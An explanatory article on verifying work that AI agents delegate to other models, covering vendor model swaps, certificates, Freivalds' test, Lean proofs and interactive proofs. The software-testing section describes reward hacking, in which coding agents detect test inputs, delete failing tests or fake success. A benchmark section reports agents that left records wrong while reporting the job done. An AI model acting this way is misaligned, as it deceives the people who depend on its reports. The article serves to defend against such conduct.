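# Verifying outsourced computation when an AI agent subcontracts work to other models

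## What a delegating agent needs to check

Verifying outsourced computation means deciding whether to rely on a result that someone else's machine produced, without producing it again. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades. It now arises with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. These agents pass parts of their work to other models, such as a larger model for a hard step, a cheaper one for bulk reading, or one that another company runs. The delegator is the agent that assigns the task and must decide whether to accept the result. The subcontractor is the model that does the task, together with whoever runs it.

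A delegating agent sends a request to an address, names the model it wants and gets back text. Nothing in this exchange proves which model answered (Bruckner 2026, *One Token Is Enough*). The reply may include a field with the model's name, but the vendor fills in that field and can return the requested name even after swapping the model. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues 2026) therefore treats the name as a claim to record.

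### An example job

For example, a small agent's owner might have 1,000 supplier contracts and want to know whether each can be ended early by the owner, and under which clause. The agent's own model can read a paragraph but misreads long legal text, so the agent sends each contract to a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) on someone else's servers. Each contract with its instructions takes about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and each answer with its reasoning takes about 1,000, so the whole job takes about 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At that price, the job costs about $16, or 1.6 cents per contract.

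Suppose an agent asks a subcontractor whether a contract allows termination. If the answer is "Yes, under clause 14.2", the agent can easily confirm it by reading that clause. If the answer is "No", the agent has no clause to check, and it can find out whether the subcontractor overlooked a termination right in a schedule at the back only by reading the whole contract, which is the work it was trying to delegate. The subcontractor can make the same kind of mistake with a "yes", by overlooking another clause that suspends 14.2 or attaches a fee to it.

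Running the large model itself is not practical for a small agent. According to the official guide for the older Kimi K2, which Wu and colleagues cite, a long-context setup needs at least 16 GPUs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the newer model in the 3-trillion-parameter class.

### Terms from machine learning and cryptography

A model's weights (or parameters) are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. To produce one token, the server runs a forward pass, which puts the text so far through layers of arithmetic with the weights and produces a score for every possible next token. Sampling software picks a token according to the scores, usually with a controlled amount of chance, and appends it to the text. The server then runs another pass, so a 1,000-token answer takes roughly 1,000 passes. The trace is the full list of intermediate values from these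 computations. Quantization means storing numbers such as the weights in fewer bits, say 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and money but shifts the scores a little.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, often 256 bits, so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same value. If a vendor publishes the hash of its weights file, that hash is a commitment, because the vendor cannot later swap the file and still match the published value. A Merkle tree commits to many items with a single value. The subcontractor hashes each of the 1,000 contract answers, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To show later that a particular answer belongs to the set, it provides the answer and ten neighbouring hashes, and the delegator recomputes the path up to the root. Ten hashes are enough because ten rounds of pairing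 can reduce up to 1,024 values to one. A commitment lets the delegator check that the data has not changed, but not that the weights or answers were right in the first place.

Two numbers from the theory of proof systems measure the quality of a check. In that theory, a prover argues for a claim and a weaker party, the verifier, tests it. Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness error is the highest probability with which a dishonest prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim. Repeating the check reduces soundness error. If it is one half per round, twenty independent rounds, with rejection at the first failure, bring it below one in a million. But more rounds also give an honest prover more chances to fail. If completeness is 99% per round, an honest prover fails at least one of the twenty rounds about 18% of the time.

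### Execution checks and answer checks

An execution check tests whether the stated model was run on the stated input with the stated settings. The computation has to be specified in detail. The specification in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) includes the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. Even with all of these fixed, rounding differences between machines can make two runs that follow the specification diverge. An answer check tests whether the returned answer is right, or meets the task's requirements, regardless of how it was produced.

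An execution check can pass when a check of the answer fails, and vice versa. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy on medical exam questions from the MedQA benchmark at 83.82%, using Google's official service. Google was running its own model, so a perfect execution check would have passed every answer, including the roughly one in six that were wrong.

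An answer can also be right even though the promised computation never happened. Suppose a vendor quietly uses a model a tenth of the promised size to look for a termination clause in a contract. If the clause is headed "Termination for convenience", the small model will probably find it. Measurements of real vendors are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues repeatedly sent 12 fixed prompts to a DeepSeek model through its official service and six other vendors, and compared the distribution of one-token replies with a trusted reference. The official service matched, while the other six deviated by more than chance allows. Yet the size of the deviation had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The sample of seven services is small, and a test from outside cannot show whether a vendor changed the weights, the precision or only the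 serving software. The finding also may not hold for long jobs. On the vendor with the most erratic output, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 82.6% in the quarter of tasks with the least exposure to the model to 13.6% in the quarter with the most. Wu and colleagues regard that link as exploratory, since timeouts and rate limits could also contribute.

An execution check is still useful to a delegator who cares only about answers, provided the delegator already knows how accurate the promised model is. Suppose the agent tested the model on 200 contracts with known answers and found 3% of its replies wrong. With proof that the same model handled a new batch of 1,000 similar contracts, the agent can expect about 30 wrong answers, although the proof does not show which ones they are.

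### Three kinds of subcontractor

How much a delegator needs to check depends on whether it can assume the subcontractor makes honest mistakes, cuts costs, or tries to get a particular wrong answer accepted.

Honest mistakes are common, and the best record of them concerns Kimi K2. Many companies sell access to this model, and Moonshot AI, which made it, received complaints that it behaved differently from one to the next. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and looks at tool calls, the structured messages by which a model asks for a search or runs a program. One measure, trigger similarity, is an F1 score that captures how far a vendor's copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. The other is the share of those calls that fit the required format. In the round of 15 November 2025, for the version K2-0905, the results included these:

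| Service | Responses with a tool call | Trigger similarity | Calls in valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (reference) | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 71.96% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |

The similarity figures need a baseline, because the model's output varies by chance. Moonshot's own service averaged 84% over repeated runs, with a low of 82.71%, and the company set the acceptable level at 80%. Nebius fell far short, with half as many tool calls as the reference. Three more vendors (Volc, Baseten and AtlasCloud) had about the same share of badly formed calls as Together. Moonshot competes with the vendors it grades, so some caution is warranted, but the causes it gives are mostly innocent: outdated software versions, wrongly formatted identifiers, and no mechanism to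 enforce the output format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the official results on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. It advises users to use copies of the model with corrected chat templates, the files that lay out a conversation in the form the model expects. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for a later version, K2 Thinking.

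A company can also make mistakes when serving its own model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A misconfiguration on some servers put occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. Anthropic's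 own evaluations did not detect the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown them. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the faults.

The compiler bug was in the sampling step, after the forward pass. Even if Anthropic had proved that the right weights produced the right scores, the text would still have been wrong. An execution check therefore has to cover everything between the request and the reply.

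If the subcontractor is honest, the delegator can trust its logs and stated settings, use published tests, and expect reported faults to be fixed. But it cannot assume that faults are spread evenly. Anthropic's misrouting was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to reach the same wrong server, so one customer could get a run of bad answers while another's spot checks found no faults.

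A subcontractor that cuts costs wants to produce an answer cheaply and does not care what the answer is. *IMMACULATE* (2026) simulates typical swaps, such as running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in place of the 70-billion one, or using 8-bit numbers where the customer expects 16-bit. Many providers could make such swaps. In October 2026 ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers for one open-weight model, and the two with the lowest input prices ran it at 4-bit precision. Those two disclosed this, but others may not. Bruckner cites an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. Bruckner also found a flagship model under a proprietary brand whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. A larger share failed in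 the grey market, where Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 11 failed an identity test based on characteristic responses. Such a test gives evidence of a swap but cannot prove one, and the three resellers may not be typical of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified.

A delegator cannot trust logs, model names or any test the vendor might recognise if the vendor may cheat to cut costs. Wu and colleagues note that when test questions are published, a vendor can pass by checking each request against the list and sending the matches to the genuine model. The delegator can still assume that the vendor responds to economic incentives. Small savings per request add up only over many requests, so the vendor has to cheat often enough for a random sample to detect it, and it has no reason to cheat if it stands to lose more than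 it saves.

Neither assumption holds for a subcontractor that wants a particular wrong answer accepted. Suppose one supplier learns that its contract is in the batch and pays the vendor to report "no" for it. The vendor can run the promised model faithfully on the other 999. Statistics over the whole batch barely change, and a delegator that rereads 50 contracts at random misses the false answer 95 times in 100. The vendor may also spend more on the deception than the honest work would have cost. If the party that trained the model planted the fault in the weights, even a perfect execution check won't detect it. The delegator can rely only on the fact that no subcontractor can break the hash function or predict random choices the delegator makes after the subcontractor has committed itself. The relevant measure is therefore soundness error, because it is a worst-case figure.

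### When delegating pays

Delegating makes sense when the price, the cost of checking and the expected loss from undetected errors together come to less than the cost of doing the job oneself. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, relate this choice to the economics of why firms keep some work in-house. For a batch of N answers the condition is

P + C + N × e × m × L < D

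where P is the price, C the cost of checking, e the share of answers that are wrong, m the share of wrong answers that slip through the check, L the average loss from each, and D the cost of doing the job oneself, including the losses from one's own mistakes.

For the contracts, P is $16. The other figures depend on the owner, but plausibly a human reviewer might charge $10,000 for the job, the model might get 3% of the contracts wrong, and each undetected error might cost $500. Without any check, the expected loss is 30 × $500 = $15,000, so delegating costs more than hiring the reviewer even though the model is almost free. A check that catches four in five errors leaves six, which cuts the expected loss to $3,000, and delegating then saves money if the check costs less than $6,984. If the vendor substitutes a weaker model that gets 10% of the contracts wrong, the same check misses 20 errors.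 The expected loss alone is then $10,000, as much as the reviewer charges, so delegating no longer saves money.

Execution checks keep e in this formula at a known level by holding the subcontractor to a model whose error rate the delegator knows. Answer checks reduce m. A subcontractor that is trying to pass off one false answer will choose the contract on which the most money depends, so the delegator should multiply the loss on that contract by the soundness error instead of using the average. The value of m also usually varies within a batch. If an answer cites a clause that does not exist or does not allow termination, reading one paragraph can bring m close to zero. If the answer is "no" because the subcontractor overlooked a clause, m stays close to one until a person or another model reads the contract again.

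## Answers that are cheap to check directly

A subcontractor that factors 8,633 by trial division has to try 24 primes to find one that divides it, but the delegator can confirm the answer "89 × 97" with one multiplication. This gap grows quickly with the size of the number. No publicly known method factors a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time on today's computers, while a laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second. The factors are a certificate, which is computer scientists' term for short evidence that lets a weaker party confirm a claim quickly. An assignment that satisfies a logical formula is also a certificate. A formula with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, but testing one takes a single pass through the formula.

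A certificate lets the agent check an answer directly, without checking how the vendor produced it. If the task is to factor a number, for example, multiplying the factors exposes a wrong answer whether the vendor ran the promised model, a cheaper one or no model at all. The check works even if someone paid the vendor to get a false answer accepted.

### Evidence that a clause exists, and evidence that none does

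A subcontractor can show that something exists by giving one example, but to show that it missed nothing, it has to account for every place where an example could be. In the contract job, the cited clause is a certificate for the answer "Yes, under clause 14.2", but an answer of "No" comes without one.

Some claims of absence do have short certificates. If a list is sorted, two neighbouring entries prove that nothing lies between them. Primality is also a claim of absence, because a prime has no smaller factor except 1, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. Both cases depend on structure that rules out many candidates at once. Nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short for logical formulas that no assignment satisfies, and most complexity theorists believe there is none. A contract also lacks such structure, because a termination right can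 sit in a schedule, a definition or a side letter.

Suppose the large model answers "yes" for 400 of the 1,000 contracts and "no" for 600, and that its 30 wrong answers consist of 10 false "yes" answers and 20 false "no" answers. The agent asks for an exact quotation with every "yes". A text search, which costs practically nothing, exposes any quotation that is not in the contract. The agent's own model then reads each quoted clause, using about 300 tokens including instructions. The 400 checks use about 120,000 tokens, which would cost 24 cents even at the large model's input price. If this check catches nine of the ten false "yes" answers (the tenth overlooks another clause that suspends the right), 21 errors remain, including all 20 false "no" answers. At $500 each, they cost $10,500, more than the $10,000 the human reviewer charges for the whole job.

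The cheap check is still useful because the owner can use it to decide where to spend money. The reviewer costs $10 per contract, so rereading only the 600 contracts with "no" answers costs $6,000. If the reviewer finds all 20 missed clauses, one error remains, and the total cost is about $6,516, including the model's fee.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Some answers can be checked quickly even without a separate certificate. The standard example is matrix multiplication, which also makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model's forward pass. Suppose a subcontractor receives two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a table C that is supposed to be their product. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or 10^9 multiplications when n = 1,000. Faster methods exist, but they still need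 considerably more than n² steps.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster test in 1977. The delegator tosses a coin n times to get a column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result, to get A(Br). It also computes Cr, and accepts if the two columns are equal. Multiplying a table by a single column takes about n² operations, and the test does this three times, so it takes about 3 × 10^6 operations instead of 10^9.

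A correct C always passes, so completeness is 1. The soundness error, the probability that a wrong C passes, is at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The test accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. That entry equals s + d × r_j, where s is the contribution of the other coin tosses. Whatever those tosses gave, the entry is s if r_j is 0 and s + d if r_j is 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the entry is zero with probability at most 1/2.

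A small example illustrates the bound. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the subcontractor returns a matrix C with 51 as the last entry. With r = (0, 1), the delegator computes A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), and rejects the answer. With r = (1, 0), both results equal (19, 43), and the delegator misses the error. Of the four possible values of r, the two with a 1 in second place reveal the error.

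Twenty independent tests bring the soundness error below one in a million and take about 6 × 10^7 operations, or 6% of the number needed to compute the product. If the delegator draws each entry of r from a million different whole numbers instead of two, then by the same argument a single test misses an error at most once in a million times.

The delegator must draw r after the subcontractor has returned C, because a subcontractor that knows r in advance can build a wrong table that agrees with the right one on that column. The test is exact for whole numbers, but models usually compute with rounded numbers, so even an honest subcontractor's C makes the two columns differ slightly. A delegator that tolerates small differences also accepts small errors.

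### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs are the strongest case of an answer that anyone can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software usually does the checking, and Lean is the most popular program for it among mathematicians. In Lean, a statement is a type, like the programming types "number" and "text", and a proof is an object of that type. A small component called the kernel checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the statement. This check doesn't require finding the proof or understanding its idea.

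Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents had written in 11 days. So a subcontractor can now deliver a proof in a form that a computer can check.

The delegator still has to trust the kernel, which can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the file exploited a missing check in the kernel and that Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

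Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt independent checkers. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in Lean and one in Nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Lean's was reported, so only the older version of Nanoda accepted the file. That supports using several checkers, provided they are up to date.

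*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that comes with a formal proof of its own consistency. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main library, in about 100 seconds. Bugs in the compiler or runtime could still let a false proof through, so a second version, con-ron, is written in another language to guard against them. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

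#### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the delegator meant. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would be noticed because nobody can prove a false statement. It is more dangerous for a statement to assume a condition that no number meets, because the statement is then trivially true and Lean will accept a short proof of it.

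The delegator also has to check which axioms a proof takes for granted, since a subcontractor could add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Lean lists them on request. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website that checked 26 of its own Lean files for the statement, compilation, axioms and agreement between kernels. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

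OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows the same gap on a larger scale. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 problems, and Xena Project found Lean code with about 45% of the manuscripts. A day later OpenAI withdrew three. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. One would expect this, since Lean's kernel rejects a step with a wrong sign, but it is weak evidence by itself because the three share one error and more than half of the 722 manuscripts had no code.

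Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By November, Xena Project had counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said only that it was sharing formalizations of many of the proofs. A delegator that assumed every theorem with Lean code had been proved in Lean would have been wrong about roughly one in eight.

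Reading the statement can be a large job. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work also exposed a flaw in a published argument for one of the steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, takes another route around the flaw.

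Nobody needs to read the proof's 43.1 million lines, but the statement it proves rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. Xena Project knew of no one who had checked these definitions carefully, and regards the existence of the proof as the best evidence that they are right. The proof could not exist if a faulty definition dropped a real group from the list, because the claim that the list is complete would be false. But a faulty definition that wrongly added an entry would only weaken the claim, and the proof could still go through. A person has to rule out this second error by reading the definitions, which come to about one line for every 7,700 in the proof.

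Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A small agent would have to rent such a machine.

This method does not apply to the contracts. Someone would first have to translate each contract into logic, and a mistake in the translation would do as much harm as a mistake in the answer.

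### Software tests and checks of the final state

Most delegated work has no formal statement, but the delegator can often check it by running a test. If the subcontractor writes a program, the delegator can run it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Passing a test shows only that the program gave the expected output on that input, but testing on randomly selected inputs supports a broader conclusion. Suppose the program extracts notice periods from contracts, and it gets all 300 right in a random sample of the contracts it will handle. If the program failed on 1% or more of such contracts, the probability of this result would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. The delegator can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but it cannot rule out a failure on one particular contract.

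This calculation assumes that the subcontractor could not prepare for the tests. A coding agent that can see the tests can write a program that recognises their inputs and returns stored answers. If it can edit the test files, it can delete a failing test or make the program report success before any test runs. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means meeting the measured criterion without doing the task. To prevent it, the delegator keeps its tests on a machine that the subcontractor cannot write to and, much as in Freivalds' test, picks fresh inputs after the program is final. It should also isolate that machine, because running untrusted code is itself risky. The Xena Project post reports taking this precaution with the Fermat files.

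Many agents are asked to change something, such as a booking or an insurance claim, and the delegator can inspect the result. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft, built ThinkingBox to test agents on such work. It has 507 tasks from retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to change database records while following several pages of company policy. A program then compares the final records with what the task required. It accepts any route to the right result, but rejects the run if a required change is missing or an unrelated record has changed. Each model attempted each task 20 times from the same starting state.

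| Model | Single runs passed | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Failed runs labelled "wrong state update" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 2.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 2.1% |

A successful trial run is poor evidence that the same agent will succeed next time. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only about one in nine every time. Claude Opus 5 was steadier, solving 47.53% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, that figure would be about 0.03%, so it solves some tasks almost every time and struggles with others.

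The last column covers runs in which the agent successfully changed a record but left the database wrong, sometimes while reporting that the job was done. A delegator that checked only for a valid tool call would have accepted them. These runs made up 10.3% of failures across 14 models, but the share varied widely. For OpenAI's older o3-pro, they made up 27.8% of failures and more than a fifth of all runs. Far more failures, 79.9%, began with a tool error or a failed lookup that the agent did not recover from, and some of those agents carried on as if the step had worked. Li and colleagues gave each failed run a single label, so some runs that left wrong records may be counted in other categories.

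Checking the final state also gets around the problem with "no" answers. To confirm that nothing else changed, a program can compare every record before and after, because a database has a known extent. ThinkingBox's databases hold between 72 and 231 rows. It is harder to know what the records should look like. The benchmark's builders worked that out for each task in advance and discarded tasks whose outcome they could not verify, which a delegator can't do as easily with its own jobs.

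### What makes a direct check possible

A delegator can check an answer directly if it has a specification that takes less effort to test than the work takes to do. The effort of checking includes writing the specification, but reuse spreads that part over more checks. In the contract job, the rule for a "yes" takes one sentence to write and applies to all 1,000 contracts. For a single refund, working out the correct final records may take as long as making the refund. The specification must also cover what the owner cares about, or the subcontractor can satisfy it with useless work.

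When a job as a whole has no such test, its parts may have one. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until its parts can be tested this way. Splitting doesn't help with the 600 "no" answers if they depend on how distant clauses interact.

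## Interactive proofs that a long calculation was done correctly

A verifier can test some claims that have no known short certificate by asking the prover random questions. For example, a prover might claim that two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks which graph the copy came from. If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same graph under different names, the copy looks the same whichever one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore survives each question with probability 1/2, and the verifier can repeat the test to reduce the chance of accepting it.

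### The formal definition

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the graph test to introduce interactive proofs. In an interactive proof for a function f, a prover and a verifier both know the input x, and the prover claims that f(x) = y. They exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier may toss coins and must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For every x, the honest prover must get the true value accepted with probability at least 2/3 (completeness), and no prover may get a false value accepted with probability above 1/3 (soundness).

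The exact constants matter little, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict makes both errors arbitrarily small. The soundness condition covers provers that have unlimited computing power and know the verifier's program but do not know its coin tosses in advance. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) explains that without coin tosses, the prover could predict every question and write down the whole conversation beforehand, so interaction would add nothing to an ordinary certificate.

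This definition doesn't limit the honest prover's running time, so it is no use to a delegator that pays for that time. In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, the honest prover's running time is polynomial in the computation's, and the verifier's is close to proportional to the input's length (Jin, 2024, *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*). A prover that takes the square of the computation's running time still meets this limit, so later work has aimed for provers whose running time is proportional to the computation's.

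### The sumcheck protocol

Most practical interactive proofs rely on the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. In this protocol, a prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains that the verifier can test this claim by evaluating the polynomial at a single random point.

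Let g(x1, x2) = x1x2 + 2x1 + 3x2, with all arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. Because 97 is prime, we can also divide by any number except 0, so these numbers form what is called a finite field. The values g(0,0), g(0,1), g(1,0) and g(1,1) are 0, 3, 2 and 6, and the prover claims that they sum to 11.

1. The prover sends the sum with the first variable left open: g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 5X + 3.
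2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 + 8 = 11, and continues. It draws a random challenge, 10, and sends it to the prover. At 10 the polynomial 5X + 3 equals 53.
3. The prover now has to justify 53. It sends g(10,X) = 13X + 20.
4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 again and gets 20 + 33 = 53. It draws a second challenge, 7, at which 13X + 20 equals 111, or 14 modulo 97.
5. The verifier evaluates g(10,7) = 70 + 20 + 21 = 111 itself. This is also 14, so it accepts.

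A sum over 40 variables has about 10^12 terms, but the verifier can check it with only 40 rounds and one evaluation of g. The verifier saves no work when there are only two variables.

Now suppose the prover claims 12. Its first message must be a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so it cannot send the true 5X + 3. It might send 6X + 3. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at no more than one point, so they agree at the random challenge with probability at most 1/97. At the challenge 10, the false polynomial gives 63 instead of the true 53, so the prover must now defend 63. It might send 23X + 20, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 63. This also agrees with the true polynomial, 13X + 20, at no more than one point. At the challenge 7 it gives 84, but g(10,7) is 14, so the verifier rejects. The prover has two chances of at most 1/97 each, so the verifier accepts a false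 claim with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%.

In general, the soundness error is at most n × d / |F|, where n is the number of variables, d the polynomial's degree and |F| the size of the field. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) notes that the bound depends on the verifier rejecting any message whose degree is too high, since the degree limits the number of points at which a false message can agree with the true one. A large field makes the error negligible. With the prime 2^61 − 1 instead of 97, the verifier accepts the false claim of 12 less than once in 10^18 attempts.

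The order of the messages matters as much as it does in Freivalds' test. A prover that knew the challenge 10 in advance could send 56X + 75. Modulo 97, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add to 12, and its value at 10 is the true 53. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would never catch it.

Sumcheck can also prove that no assignment satisfies a logical formula. The prover and verifier turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 on every satisfying assignment and 0 on the others, and the prover shows that its sum over all assignments is 0. For a formula with 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds, but the honest prover has to add up about 10^30 values, so the protocol is not doubly efficient for this problem.

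### Chaining sumchecks from the output back to the input

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol, now known as GKR, that avoids this explosion for calculations arranged in layers. It turns a claim about the output, one layer at a time, into a claim about the input, which the verifier can check itself.

Suppose a calculation takes the inputs 2, 3, 5 and 7, multiplies them in pairs to get 6 and 35, and adds the products to get 41. The verifier knows the inputs and the claimed output but not the middle layer. The line V(X) = 29X + 6 encodes that layer, because it equals 6 at 0 and 35 at 1. The output is V(0) + V(1), so sumcheck applies. The prover sends 29X + 6, and the verifier confirms that 6 + 35 = 41 and draws the challenge 10. Modulo 97, V(10) is 5. This reduces the claim that the output is 41 to the claim that V(10) = 5, which concerns only the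 middle layer.

The verifier then checks V(10) against the inputs. The line A(X) = 3X + 2 encodes the first factor of each product (2 and 5), and B(X) = 4X + 3 encodes the second (3 and 7). Because V is a line, V(10) equals −9 × V(0) + 10 × V(1). The weights −9 and 10 are the values of 19X − 9 at X = 0 and X = 1, so V(10) is the sum of (19X − 9) × A(X) × B(X) over those two points. A second sumcheck can test this sum. The prover multiplies out the three factors and sends 34X³ + 21X² + 58X + 43. Its values at 0 and 1 are 43 and 59, and they add up to 5 modulo 97. The verifier draws the challenge 4, where the polynomial equals 71. It works out A(4) = 14 and B(4) = 19 from the inputs, multiplies them by 19 × 4 − 9 = 67, gets 71 modulo 97 again, and accepts.

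In a longer calculation, 2, 3, 5 and 7 would be another middle layer. The prover would supply the values 14 and 19, and the verifier would have two claims to check. If it followed up each claim separately, the number of claims would double at every layer, as *zkBridge* (2022) points out, and reach about 10^15 after 50 layers. The verifier therefore merges the two claims into one. The prover sends the layer's polynomial along the line through the two points, here 5T + 14, which equals 14 at T = 0 and 19 at T = 1. The verifier picks a random T and follows up only the claimed value at that point on the line.

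For arbitrary wiring, GKR runs sumcheck on this equation:

V_i(z) = Σ [ add_i(z,b,c) × (V_{i+1}(b) + V_{i+1}(c)) + mult_i(z,b,c) × V_{i+1}(b) × V_{i+1}(c) ]

Here V_i encodes the values in layer i, with layers counted from the output, and the sum runs over all pairs of positions b and c in the next layer. The factor add_i is 1 if the value at position z is computed by adding the values at b and c, and 0 otherwise. The factor mult_i does the same for multiplication. Each factor extends to a polynomial, so z can also be a random point.

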